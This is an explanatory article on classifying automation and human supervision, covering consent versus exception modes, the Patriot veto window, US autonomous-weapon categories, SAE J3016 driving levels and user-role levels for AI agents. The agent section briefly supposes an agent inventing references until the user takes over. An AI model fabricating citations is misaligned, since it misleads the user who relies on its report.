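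The rule about later stages ranks some systems that a stage-by-stage comparison leaves unordered. For example, a system at (6,1,1,1) helps only to gather information, and one at (1,1,6,1) helps only to decide. The rule places the second higher. This is plausible when later automation builds on earlier automation, as it usually does, since a computer that suggests a manoeuvre has normally gathered and analysed the data too. But then the later system is already at least as high at every stage, so the rule is unnecessary.

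The rule is open to dispute in the cases where it makes a difference. A hoist that lifts a load at the press of a button automates only implementation, while a program that diagnoses disease from scans automates mainly analysis. If both are fully automatic at their own stage, the hoist has the higher degree of automation under the rule, but this ranking is a poor measure of how much thinking each machine has taken over from a person.

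The rule also requires levels to be comparable across stages. Ruscio and colleagues designed their six levels to have the same meaning in every column. Save and Feuerberg's columns differ in length and wording, so the shared number does not make C4 and D4 equivalent.

Even with all three rules, Systems A and B cannot be ranked. A has higher levels at the early stages and B at the later ones, and there is no accepted measure of how many levels of acquisition equal one level of decision making. Experimenters can avoid the problem by choosing conditions that never trade one stage against another, but a buyer deciding between two finished products may not be able to.

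## How can supervision be classified by mode instead of by level?

Classifying supervision by mode means recording how the person takes part, without deciding which system is more automated. The controller chooses a solution with System A and approves or rejects one with System B. These roles are easy to describe, even though the two systems have no clear ranking.

### Consent and exception

Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, used two such modes in his work on cockpit automation in the 1990s. In *management by consent*, the machine acts only after a person approves. In *management by exception*, it acts unless a person objects. These correspond to levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale. Billings placed them on a continuum from direct manual control to autonomous operation, but they can be told apart without that order, because when the person doesn't respond, the machine waits under management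 by consent and goes ahead under management by exception.

A machine may get no reply because the supervisor agrees with its plan, hasn't noticed it, is busy with something else or doesn't understand it, or because the radio link has failed. The machine usually can't detect which reason applies. Whatever the reason, silence has the effect of a refusal under management by consent and of agreement under management by exception.

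The US Patriot air defence system can work by exception, which means it notifies the operator when it detects a target and fires unless the operator vetoes within about 15 seconds. In an Army Research Laboratory report, *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) credit Patriot's fully automatic, operator-monitored mode with successes against ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars. They also attribute an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces to the system misclassifying what it was tracking. Missy Cummings and her colleagues attribute the deaths of three allied airmen to the short veto window, because the operators could not establish in 15 seconds that the targets were friendly aircraft. The two explanations are compatible, since the computer made the mistake and the operators had too little time to catch it.

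The better default depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the machine's plan is right with probability *p*, failing to take a right action does harm *D*, and taking a wrong one does harm *H*. Suppose also that people always decide correctly when they respond, and stay silent with probability *s* whether the plan is right or wrong. The average harm from silence is *spD* under consent and *s*(1 − *p*)*H* under exception, so exception is the better default when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*.

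If the machine is right 95% of the time, management by exception is better than management by consent only if a wrong action does less than 19 times as much harm as missing a correct one. The probability that the operator stays silent cancels out of the comparison, so a more attentive operator reduces the expected harm under both arrangements but does not change which is better.

The calculation makes management by consent look better than it is, because it assumes that people check what they approve. An operator who has seen the machine be right many times may approve a bad plan out of habit, and the plan then goes ahead just as it would have under management by exception.

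### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* if they must act before the machine proceeds, *on the loop* if they can watch and intervene, and *out of the loop* if they have no part in the decision. The person is in the loop under management by consent and on the loop under management by exception.

Besides management by exception, "on the loop" also describes an operator who cannot veto an action beforehand but can stop or reverse it once it has begun, like the supervisor of the undersea vehicle at level 7. The value of this late intervention depends on whether the action is reversible. An operator can turn back a vehicle that has taken a poor route but cannot undo a missile strike on an aircraft.

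The word "loop" is also ambiguous unless the writer specifies the decision it refers to. A pilot using an autopilot is outside the control loop that holds the altitude, but is inside the loop for the decision to change altitude if the flight computer needs the pilot's approval first.

These terms are common in military discussions, but Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) cautions that they are not universally agreed legal classifications. How much control humans actually have depends on the system's design, how a force deploys it and whether an operator can intervene before an attack.

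### The US weapons categories

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has categories similar to the three loop terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a short guide for members of Congress, pairs the two sets of terms as follows.

| Category | Who selects the target? | What can the operator do next? | Loop term |
|---|---|---|---|
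| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Sometimes nothing | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Stop the attack before unacceptable damage occurs | On the loop |
| Autonomous | The weapon | Nothing further is necessary for it to attack | Out of the loop |

The three rows overlap. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that this definition includes operator-supervised weapons. The directive therefore has two main categories, with supervised weapons as a subset of the autonomous ones, and readers who take "autonomous" to mean "out of the loop" will wrongly exclude supervised weapons.

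The main distinction is who selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, determine when to fire and steer itself to the target. The category includes some "fire and forget" missiles, whose operator is in the loop when choosing the target but cannot control the missile after launch.

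A Patriot battery can change category when its crew switches modes. In semi-automatic mode, the operator must order each attack, so the battery is a semi-autonomous weapon. In automatic mode, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

The term "specific target group" is harder to apply. Outlook India describes a Russian drone strike that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. According to a *New York Times* investigation, operators directed the drone towards the station, and onboard software then chose a specific target, apparently some propane tanks. The US directive does not govern Russian weapons, but the case is a good test of its definitions. The drone was semi-autonomous if the target was the station, which the operators selected, but autonomous if the target was the tanks, which the drone selected.

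Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* raises the same doubt about how well the definitions handle different kinds of target group, and says that people routinely conflate the categories. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, questions what the categories apply to. It argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, along with the drone or missile that delivers the force. This matters because an operator who approves a target from such software is formally in the loop, even if the software has already discarded every alternative.

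The label can affect whether a new weapon needs approval from senior officials. Autonomous weapons generally do, but Breaking Defense reported that some operator-supervised systems are exempt. The exemptions mainly cover systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that arrive very quickly or in large numbers, when a supervisor has the least time to intervene.

The 2023 text also removed the word "human" before "operator". However, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the directive defines an operator as a person, so the role is still not open to machines.

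The definitions may soon change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline passed in early September, and officials were still revising the text that month, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome bazate pe*, a summary of *Washington Post* reporting in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. At United Nations talks in Geneva the same month, the United States and Russia got a draft rule removed that would have required a person to verify targets identified by AI before an attack. The rule would have required management by consent for those targets.

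### Shared and traded control

Consent and exception concern authority over one action. Hawley and colleagues, following Sheridan, distinguish two modes by how a person and a machine divide a continuing task. In *shared control*, the person and the computer control different aspects of the system at the same time. In *traded control*, one takes over from the other, either as a backup or as a complete replacement.

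A driver using cruise control shares control of the car with the computer, which regulates the speed while the driver steers. When the driver brakes and the cruise control switches off, the driver takes back control of the speed, which is a trade of control, so one trip can include both modes. A Patriot operator who switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode to deal with a ballistic missile trades control to the computer.

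With shared control, designers have to decide which tasks to give to the person and which to the computer, while with traded control they have to decide when control should pass from one to the other. The timing of these handovers is closely connected to loss of awareness. A driver who takes over the whole car after an hour of automated driving may need time to work out what is happening, unlike one who has been steering all along.

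Sheridan also describes cooperative forms of control, in which one party starts an action and the other refines it. His definition of "shared control" includes cruise control, even though the computer offers the driver no options. Endsley and Kaber use the term more narrowly, for a level at which the computer helps to generate options.

### Who changes the arrangement?

Rouse had asked why a function should belong permanently to either the person or the machine. If the allocation can change during use, the machine changes it in *adaptive automation* and the person changes it in *adaptable automation*.

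Suppose a computer can give routine radio instructions in place of an air traffic controller. An adaptive version might take over this task whenever the controller has more than twenty aircraft to handle, and give it back when the number falls. An adaptable version would take over only when the controller pressed a key.

An advantage of the adaptive version is that it can help overloaded people, who may have no attention to spare for delegating work. The controller with twenty-five aircraft needs help most but is least likely to stop and ask for it. An advantage of the adaptable version is that people know who is doing what, because they make the change themselves. If the computer takes over unexpectedly, the controller may repeat an instruction, or leave one out because they think the computer has sent it. The adaptive version also needs a reliable sign that the person is overloaded. The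 number of aircraft is a crude sign, because eight aircraft in a thunderstorm may be harder to manage than twenty on parallel routes.

Consent and exception can also apply to the handover of a task. The computer might offer to take over the radio and wait for approval, or announce that it will take over in ten seconds unless the controller objects. These arrangements fall between the adaptive and adaptable versions, because the computer proposes the handover but the controller can approve or block it. A full description therefore needs to give one mode for the instructions and another for the handover.

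Sheridan (2011), in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, aims to sharpen the distinctions between the five easily confused concepts in his title. Allocation authority is the power to decide who does what, while the level of automation describes the resulting division of work. In the radio example, the adaptive and adaptable versions may have exactly the same division of work but differ in who decides it.

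Adaptive control, an older engineering term, has a different meaning again. An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings as conditions change, as when an autopilot responds more gently at high speed because the aircraft's controls have become more sensitive. It can do this without changing the pilot's share of the work.

Sheridan defined modes of human supervisory adaptation using terms from control engineering. He also proposed taxonomies for comparing adaptive automation in direct and supervisory control. The comparison is useful because different tasks are reallocated in each case. Reallocation in direct control determines who operates the controls, but in supervisory control the machine already operates them, so reallocation may instead involve planning, monitoring or the right to intervene.

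### Schemes based on functions

The five supervisory functions offer another way to classify such arrangements. Sheridan and Hennessy use a matrix to assess which functions matter in which plant conditions. Its rows are the functions, and its columns are the four conditions, such as normal operation or a fault. Sheridan and Hennessy call these conditions "control modes", but the term does not refer to modes of supervision.

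Because either the person or the computer may perform a given function, an analyst could also write "person", "computer" or "both" in each relevant cell. The table would then show, for example, that a computer plans a plant's normal operation while a person plans the response to a fault. Sometimes the cells are still too broad. For the nuclear plants of the time, the fault column would need to be split into extreme and milder faults.

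The columns also help explain why designers kept people in these systems. Engineers in the early 1980s believed that people were far better than computers at finding the best course of action in unusual circumstances, partly because nobody could write down the equations and criteria a computer would need for such cases. A single label based on the plant's normal operation would leave out the conditions in which the person was most important.

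Cummings and colleagues looked inside the decision itself. Their human–automation collaboration taxonomy divides decision making into three roles:

- The **moderator** keeps the process moving, for example by starting it or prompting the next step.
- The **generator** analyses the data and produces possible solutions.
- The **decider** makes the final choice and holds the power of veto.

Each role receives a score from 2 (the person) to −2 (the computer), with 0 for balanced collaboration. Patriot in automatic mode scores (−2, −2, 1) because the computer sets the pace and produces the only solution, but the person has more authority than the computer over the final decision. It is at level 6 on the ten-level scale.

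The moderator role specifies whether the operator or the computer starts the search for a detour, which the short version of level 6 leaves out. The generator role also allows for solutions that the two build together. For example, a person might set the constraints for a route while the computer searches within them, an arrangement that none of the ten levels describes.

Cummings and colleagues tried the scheme on three interfaces that 20 US Navy personnel used to match Tomahawk missiles to missions. People set the pace and made the final choice in all three, so only the generator score varied.

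| Interface | Scores | How the user found a match | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 2) | Mostly by hand, from tables of data | Not significantly different from 2 |
| 2 | (2, 0, 2) | By hand, or by steering an automatic search and editing the result | Not significantly different from 1 |
| 3 | (2, −1, 2) | By steering an automatic search with fewer criteria | Significantly worse than 1 and 2 |

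The scheme revealed a difference between these interfaces that a scale of authority would not show, but it did not isolate the cause. The third interface was also entirely graphical and hid the raw data, and either change could have made the task harder.

For Patriot, Cummings and colleagues suggested giving the operator sole authority over the final decision and a larger part in generating solutions, while leaving the computer to set the pace. This would replace management by exception with management by consent. It would protect friendly aircraft when the operator is unsure, but a real missile would get through if the operator did not respond in time. The scores help a designer identify the options, but choosing between them still requires estimating the harm from each kind of error.

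### Putting capability on a separate axis

All these schemes describe how people and machines divide the work, but not how sophisticated the machine is or how much harm its decisions could do. The defence analyst Paul Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz treated these as three separate dimensions in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015): the command relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision it automates.

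They used a toaster and a landmine to show why the third dimension is necessary. Both devices are simple, and neither involves a person once it is switched on or armed, so they match on the first two dimensions. But they differ enormously in the risk attached to the decision. Complexity can also vary independently of human involvement. A self-driving car that asks before changing lanes is far more sophisticated than a landmine but leaves more of the decision to a person.

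Monika Simmler, a legal scholar, and Ruth Frischknecht similarly distinguish *automation* from *technical autonomy* in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (2021). Automation is about how a task is divided between person and machine, from a machine that offers a decision to one that carries it out without human involvement. Technical autonomy is about the machine's own properties, such as whether people can follow its workings, predict its output and expect it to stay the same as it learns.

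Imagine two programs that approve loan applications unless a clerk objects. One follows ten written rules, and the other uses a model that its developers retrain every month and nobody can fully explain. Both are equally automated and give the clerk the same veto, but the clerk using the second program has much less basis for deciding whether to object. This difference is important for Simmler and Frischknecht's question of who should be responsible when such arrangements cause harm, because it is harder to blame a clerk for failing to veto a decision that no one could have predicted or checked.

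### Can automation and human control both be high?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, separated the axes more radically in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He objected to one-dimensional scales such as the ten levels because they imply that more automation must mean less human control. His alternative has two axes, human control and computer automation, each running from low to high. His examples include:

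| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Taking a picture with a digital camera |
| **Low human control** | A music box, a mousetrap | An airbag, a pacemaker |

The assumption that Shneiderman rejects does hold for authority over a single decision. From level 5 to level 7, authority over the detour moves from the operator to the computer. The original ten levels covered only a single decision, so his objection is weaker against them when they are used within that scope.

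However, this assumption fails for a whole task, which contains many decisions. A digital camera can set the focus and exposure while the photographer decides where to stand, what to include and when to press the button. This is shared control, in which the automation takes over some decisions and leaves the photographer with more attention for the rest. If the photographer can also switch to manual focus, the automation is adaptable, and the photographer has final authority even over the parts that the camera normally handles.

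People can also exercise control in advance. The undersea operator who lists five acceptable routes and lets the vehicle choose among them authorises a high degree of automation but still controls where the vehicle may go.

Shneiderman's claim that control is high in these cases is strongest if "control" means getting the result one wants. A good autofocus increases control in this sense, because more pictures come out as the photographer intended. If control means making the choices oneself, autofocus reduces it unless the photographer can override the camera in time.

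The camera example shows that automation doesn't always reduce human control, but designers can't always provide both. An airbag must inflate within a fraction of a second of a crash, which is too fast for a driver to approve or veto it. The driver can exercise control only beforehand, for example by choosing the car or switching off the passenger airbag.

Neither axis has a unit of measurement, so two analysts could agree on every fact about a Patriot battery in automatic mode and still place it differently. One might place it near the top because the operator has a veto, and the other near the bottom because the operator has only 15 seconds to use it.

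## How do standards for cars and unmanned vehicles assign a level?

Analysts assign a level of driving automation to a feature of a car by answering a few questions from J3016, a standard from SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers). The questions are about what the feature does and what it leaves to a person, so analysts who have the same design documents don't need to judge how "high" the automation is.

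SAE first issued J3016 in January 2014 and has revised it several times. The current edition, SAE International's *SAE J3016 (SEP2026)* (2026), is dated 20 September 2026. It keeps the six levels, 0 to 5, but describes them in plainer words, with a warning that these short descriptions are not the definitions. The international version, ISO/SAE PAS 22736, no longer matches the SAE standard. It was technically equivalent to the 2021 SAE edition, according to iTeh's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. On its project page, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the German standards body DIN gives August 2023 as the start of work on a successor.

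### The terms behind the levels

SAE International's *J3016* (2021) separates driving into parts, and the levels depend on who performs each part.

- **The dynamic driving task** is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights or the horn. It excludes choosing the destination and when to travel.
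- **Object and event detection and response** is the part of that task that involves noticing things such as a pedestrian or a closed lane, and reacting to them.
- **Fallback** is what happens when a relevant part fails or the car leaves the conditions for which the feature was designed. Either a person takes over or stops the car, or the system brings it to a *minimal risk condition*, meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.
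- **The operational design domain** is the set of conditions in which an automated driving feature is designed to work. It might be a motorway in dense traffic, or one district of a city in dry weather.

### Five questions

An analyst can find the level of a feature by answering these questions in order.

1. Does the feature steer or control speed continuously? If not, the level is 0.
2. Does it do both at once? If it does only one, the level is 1.
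3. Does it also do all the detecting and responding, so that it performs the whole driving task? If not, the level is 2.
4. Can it always perform the fallback without a person? If not, the level is 3.
5. Does it work only in a limited domain? If so, the level is 4. If it works wherever and whenever a person could drive, the level is 5.

| Level and 2021 name | Steering and speed | Detection and response | Fallback |
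|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1. Driver assistance | Driver and feature | Mostly driver | Driver |
| 2. Partial driving automation | Feature | Mostly driver | Driver |
| 3. Conditional driving automation | Feature | Feature | A person ready to take over |
| 4. High driving automation | Feature | Feature | Feature |
| 5. Full driving automation | Feature | Feature | Feature |

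The third question makes the biggest difference to the person in the driving seat. The website article *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the rule of thumb that anyone expected to pay attention is still driving, even if the car is steering and braking. At level 3, the person no longer has to watch the road but must respond when the car prompts them.

The answer to the fourth question depends on the word "always". Suppose a motorway feature can pull onto the hard shoulder and stop if a sensor fails, but cannot stop safely where there is no shoulder. The feature is at level 3, because a fallback that works only in some circumstances does not qualify it for level 4 under the 2021 edition.

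A level 5 car may still stop in conditions that would stop every human driver, such as a severe blizzard.

Like the ten-level scale for decisions, J3016 combines several variables into a single scale. The second question concerns how many kinds of movement the feature controls, the third and fourth concern the person's duties, and the fifth concerns the range of conditions. As a result, a level 4 shuttle moving slowly around a closed campus may have a far easier driving task than a level 3 feature at motorway speed.

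Sources disagree about whether the levels have an order. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that J3016 calls its levels "nominal rather than ordinal", meaning they are names for categories, but that people still use them as a scale. An industry consortium's *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* treats each higher level as including the capabilities of the lower ones and reducing the driver's role. The two positions are compatible if the order refers only to how much of the driving is left to a person. The order does not rank features by quality, safety or the difficulty of the roads.

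### One car at several levels

The level applies to a feature in use, so the level of a car with several features depends on which of them are switched on. The imaginary car below has features based mainly on the examples in the 2021 edition.

| Feature | What it does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Keeps a set distance from the car ahead | 1 |
| Motorway assistance | Keeps that distance and steers within the lane, while the driver watches | 2 |
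| Traffic jam feature | Performs the whole driving task in dense motorway traffic, but needs a person to take over when the traffic clears | 3 |
| Automated parking | Drives the empty car to a space in a designated car park | 4 |
| Automatic emergency braking | Brakes briefly when a collision threatens | None |

On a shopping trip, the owner drives to the motorway by hand, which is level 0, and then switches on motorway assistance, which is level 2. In a traffic jam, the owner starts the traffic jam feature, which is level 3. When the traffic clears, the car signals the owner to take over, and the level returns to 0. At the shops, the owner gets out and sends the car off to park itself at level 4. The owner has to drive or supervise for most of the trip, even though an advertisement could describe this as "a car with level 4 automation".

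The level also depends on what the designers expect the person to do, regardless of what the person actually does. If the owner falls asleep while motorway assistance is on, the feature is still level 2 and the owner is still the driver. An analyst can therefore assign a level without observing anyone, but cannot infer from it that the driver is awake.

For the same reason, the level is a poor measure of what the technology can do. Two manufacturers might install identical cameras and software, but one tells the driver to watch the road and the other designs its feature for a driver who looks away. The first feature would be level 2 and the second level 3. *Automated driving*, an early summary of the levels, explains that they indicate minimum rather than maximum capabilities.

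### What the levels leave out

J3016 gives automatic emergency braking no level because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. The standard also excludes electronic stability control, which corrects a skid, and systems that only warn the driver. A car with all these systems and no other automation is at level 0, even though they may prevent more crashes than a level 2 feature that makes a motorway journey more comfortable.

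A feature's name may not show whether it has a level. J3016 lists lane keeping assistance among its exclusions, yet Kim and colleagues, who describe it as helping to keep the car centred in its lane, put it at level 1. A feature that steers continuously is at level 1, but one that only nudges the car when it drifts over the line is a momentary intervention and has no level. Manufacturers can sell both under similar names, so the analyst has to find out whether the steering is continuous.

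J3016 also includes little about the people who supervise from outside the car. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's driverless taxis as its example of level 4. Nobody drives these taxis from inside, but the 2021 edition of J3016 lists jobs for whoever runs a fleet of driverless vehicles: checking that they are ready, dispatching them, authorising trips, managing emergencies and arranging remote assistance. In Sheridan's terms, these jobs are planning, monitoring and intervening. Two taxi fleets could both be at level 4 while one has a person for every three cars and the other has one for every hundred. The level does not record this difference, which matters to anyone studying supervisory control.

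The way J3016 was developed helps explain these omissions. For the 2021 edition, SAE's committee worked with an ISO group that, according to SAE International, included representatives of nine countries. SAE's experts are volunteers from across the industry who formally take part as individuals. Such a group can agree more easily on who steers and who watches than on how safe a car must be, because a safety requirement would favour some products over others. J3016 accordingly describes itself as a taxonomy and not a safety standard. *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (SAE International, 2021), an interview, describes the committee's aim as keeping J3016 at a high "Constitution" level and letting other task forces work out narrower definitions consistent with it.

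Excluding momentary systems also keeps the number of categories small. If every brief intervention counted, nearly all modern cars would move up from level 0, and the label would no longer separate drivers who must do everything from those who have continuous help. The exclusion makes sense for describing the driver's role, but it would be a bad choice for an insurer trying to predict crashes, who would want to know about emergency braking first.

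Governments have attached legal consequences to the levels. China has issued two mandatory standards, one for level 2 and one for levels 3 and 4. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that carmakers there had often avoided blame after a crash by arguing that the feature was only an assistant and the driver had failed to pay attention. Under the new rules, they will bear some legal responsibility at levels 3 and 4. This gives carmakers a reason to design for level 2, where the driver is still responsible for paying attention, even if their technology could do more. Some had also advertised "L2.9" driving, but J3016 has no such level, because its question of whether the driver has to watch the road can only be answered yes or no.

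### The driver who doesn't respond

At level 3, safety depends on a person who has been allowed to stop watching. When the car issues a request to intervene, J3016 expects that person to respond appropriately. Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, and Sheridan criticised this rule in a 2018 article, *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*. Inagaki's lecture slides, *何のための自動運転* ("What is automated driving for?") (稲垣, 2018), summarise their case against the 2016 edition of J3016.

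In the basic arrangement in J3016, the system disengages a certain time after asking the driver to take over. If the driver has not done so by then, nobody is controlling the car. If the limit is ten seconds, a car at 120 km/h travels 333 metres in the time that a driver who was reading has to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel.

Inagaki and Sheridan compared the basic request with three alternative ways of handing control back to the driver. They took the alternatives from the ten-level scale, with an extra level, 6.5, at which the machine acts and informs the person at the same time.

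| Request | Message to the driver | If the driver ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | Take over; the system will disengage once it has confirmed that you are driving | The car keeps control and works towards a minimal risk condition |
| Level 6 | Take over within a set time, or veto the handover | The system disengages when the time is up, and nobody is driving |
| Basic J3016 request | Take over within a set time | The system disengages when the time is up, and nobody is driving |
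| Level 6.5 | Take over immediately; the system is disengaging now | Nobody is driving from that moment |

With a level 5 request (management by consent), the car hands over control only if the driver agrees. With a level 6 request (management by exception), it hands over control unless the driver objects, which is dangerous when the driver may be asleep.

Using utility functions, which assign a value to each possible outcome, they ranked the level 5 request best, followed by level 6, the basic request and level 6.5. A simplified example gives the same order. Suppose that out of 100 drivers, 90 take over in time, six realise that they can't and would veto the handover if they could, and four notice nothing. The level 5 request leaves no cars without a driver, the level 6 request leaves four, and the basic request leaves ten, because the six drivers can't veto the handover. Level 6.5 leaves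 all 100 cars without a driver at least briefly, since even an attentive person needs a moment to take the wheel.

The example assumes that the car can stop safely by itself, which a level 3 feature may not be able to do everywhere. This assumption also made the best request, level 5, hard to classify. Inagaki argued that a car with this request was no longer at level 3, because it did not rely on the driver's response. It also did not fit level 4 as the 2016 edition described it, where the system copes without asking for help. It matched "high automation" in the 2014 edition, where the system kept driving if the driver failed to respond. Inagaki and Sheridan proposed that SAE either widen level 3 to include this arrangement or add it as a new level between 3 and 4.

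SAE did not add a level, but it did revise this part of the text. SAE International's *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* lists clearer language on the distinction between levels 3 and 4 as the chief revision of 2021. Two passages in that edition bear on the critique:

- A level 4 feature may ask someone in the driving seat to take over, provided that it reaches a minimal risk condition by itself if nobody does. The level 5 request therefore now has a place at level 4, as long as the car can always carry out its side of the arrangement.
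- For level 3, SAE International describes a *failure mitigation strategy*, which brings the car to a controlled stop in its path if the person has failed to respond for a prolonged period.

The second passage only partly answers what could happen to the sleeping driver. The controlled stop is a function of the vehicle, not of the automated driving system, and a stop in the car's own path may leave it standing in a motorway lane. J3016 is not a safety standard, so it cannot oblige a manufacturer to provide the function. Two features can therefore both be at level 3 and still differ on the point that worried Inagaki and Sheridan. The short description of level 3 in the 2026 edition still relies on a person to drive after an alert or an evident malfunction. Regulators can require what J3016 cannot, and the new Chinese standards set minimum requirements for such emergency manoeuvres.

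Inagaki also asked whether SAE should have called its categories modes instead of levels, because a higher level of driving automation is not a better one. The German Federal Highway Research Institute has since published a scheme that uses modes. According to Kim and colleagues, its three modes (assisted, automated and autonomous) differ in what the person has to do.

### Rating an unmanned vehicle in its surroundings

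J3016 treats the environment as a boundary on a feature's operational design domain, the conditions in which the feature is designed to work. Outside those conditions, the feature should hand over control or stop. Heavy snow may make a level 4 taxi unusable, but it doesn't change the feature's level.

That approach suits roads, which are fairly uniform and have known rules. It is less useful for a robot searching a collapsed building, where nobody can list the conditions in advance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) coordinated a different approach for such machines. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) is meant to help people describe and measure the autonomy of unmanned systems. It is the second version of the framework's vocabulary, and its contributors came from the US armed forces, other government agencies and companies such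 as Boeing.

ALFUS rates a machine's *contextual autonomous capability* on three axes: the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment, and human independence, or how much the machine can do without a person. A rating applies to a machine doing a particular job in a particular place.

A hypothetical tracked robot has to search six rooms and mark the position of anyone it finds, first in an empty warehouse and then in a building damaged by an earthquake.

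| | Warehouse | Damaged building |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Search six rooms | Search six rooms |
| Environment | Flat floor, good light, strong radio signal | Rubble, dust, weak radio signal |
| Time the operator spends steering in a one-hour search | 6 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Share of the hour without steering by the operator | 90% | 40% |

The same robot with the same software now scores higher for the difficulty of the environment and lower for human independence. As with System A and System B, nobody can say which result shows more autonomy without deciding how to weigh the difficulty of the rubble against the minutes of human help.

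An evaluator can assign a J3016 level from design documents, but an ALFUS rating requires field trials. The evaluators must define the mission precisely enough for another team to repeat it, and describe the environment in measurable terms such as obstacle height, light level and radio signal strength. They must also record how often the operator steps in and for how long.

The record of the operator's help is of little use without a record of whether the robot succeeded. If the radio failed in the first minute, the operator could not intervene, and the robot would appear almost perfectly independent even if it spent the rest of the hour stuck against a wall. The evaluator would have to count only searches that met a set standard, or report the success rate alongside the rating.

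Testers also have to run many trials. If the robot completes eight searches out of ten, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 49% to 94%. Ten more trials in the warehouse would narrow the range there but reveal little about how well the robot searches the rubble. Each new environment needs its own set of trials, so a thorough ALFUS rating requires a lot of testing for any machine that people intend to use in many places.

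## How are levels applied to AI agents?

An AI agent is software that plans a task and takes actions to complete it, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment system. A program that drafts an email is an agent in this sense only if it also takes actions such as looking up the address and sending the email.

Companies define "AI agent" differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which stresses completing tasks independently for the user, with Anthropic's, which stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. Software that asks permission before every step fits Anthropic's definition better than OpenAI's. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

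### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's developers design it to operate without the user's involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role and list the controls that each role requires.

| Level and role | What the user can do | What the interface must provide |
|---|---|---|
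| 1. Operator | Plan and direct the work, calling on the agent for particular subtasks | Planning by the user, and a way to start or approve each action |
| 2. Collaborator | Plan and work alongside the agent, edit its output and take over at any point | Handover of control in both directions, and a shared view of progress |
| 3. Consultant | Contribute preferences and expertise, and ask for changes | Ways to give detailed feedback as well as simple approvals |
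| 4. Approver | Approve consequential actions and help when the agent is stuck | Requests for approval, under conditions the user can set |
| 5. Observer | Read the activity logs and shut the agent down | An emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same request, from a user who wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

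As an operator, the user decides to look for reports, and the agent suggests search terms. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's draft plan, keeps the data analysis and leaves the reading to the agent. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over that part. As a consultant, the user may be unable to take over or edit the plan directly, but can ask the agent to postpone the data analysis, and the agent rewrites the plan.

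An approver sees the plan, but the agent doesn't ask for comments on it. The agent stops when it needs a password, and it asks the approver to confirm its choice of format before writing the report. An observer makes the request and receives a finished report.

Agents wait for approval near both ends of this scale, so an "approve" button does not show an agent's level. At level 1, the agent may suggest an action but waits for the user to accept it, and at level 4 it waits before consequential actions. Both are management by consent. The levels differ in how much the agent does between approvals, which might be one search at level 1 and several hours of work at level 4.

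Management by exception has no level of its own. For example, an agent might announce that it will email a report to a client in ten minutes unless the user objects. The user has more power than an observer, who can only shut everything down, but unlike an approver, does not have to approve the email.

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent. In one of their examples, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent, making the chatbot that agent's user. The medical agent could be at level 1, under the constant direction of the chatbot as its operator, without any person overseeing its work. Anyone using the scale to describe human supervision has to trace the chain of requests back to a person.

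### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Their example keeps the model, tools and computer the same at all five levels and changes only how the agent involves the user. A very capable agent can be at a low level if it has to consult the user before each action, and a weak one can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. A developer might choose a low level so that the user keeps practising a skill.

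They also distinguish autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. In practice, agency depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has low agency and high autonomy.

Developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, but this works best for lowering autonomy. They can always do that by adding approvals, however capable the agent is. They can also remove approvals from an agent that makes frequent mistakes, but it would then be of little use.

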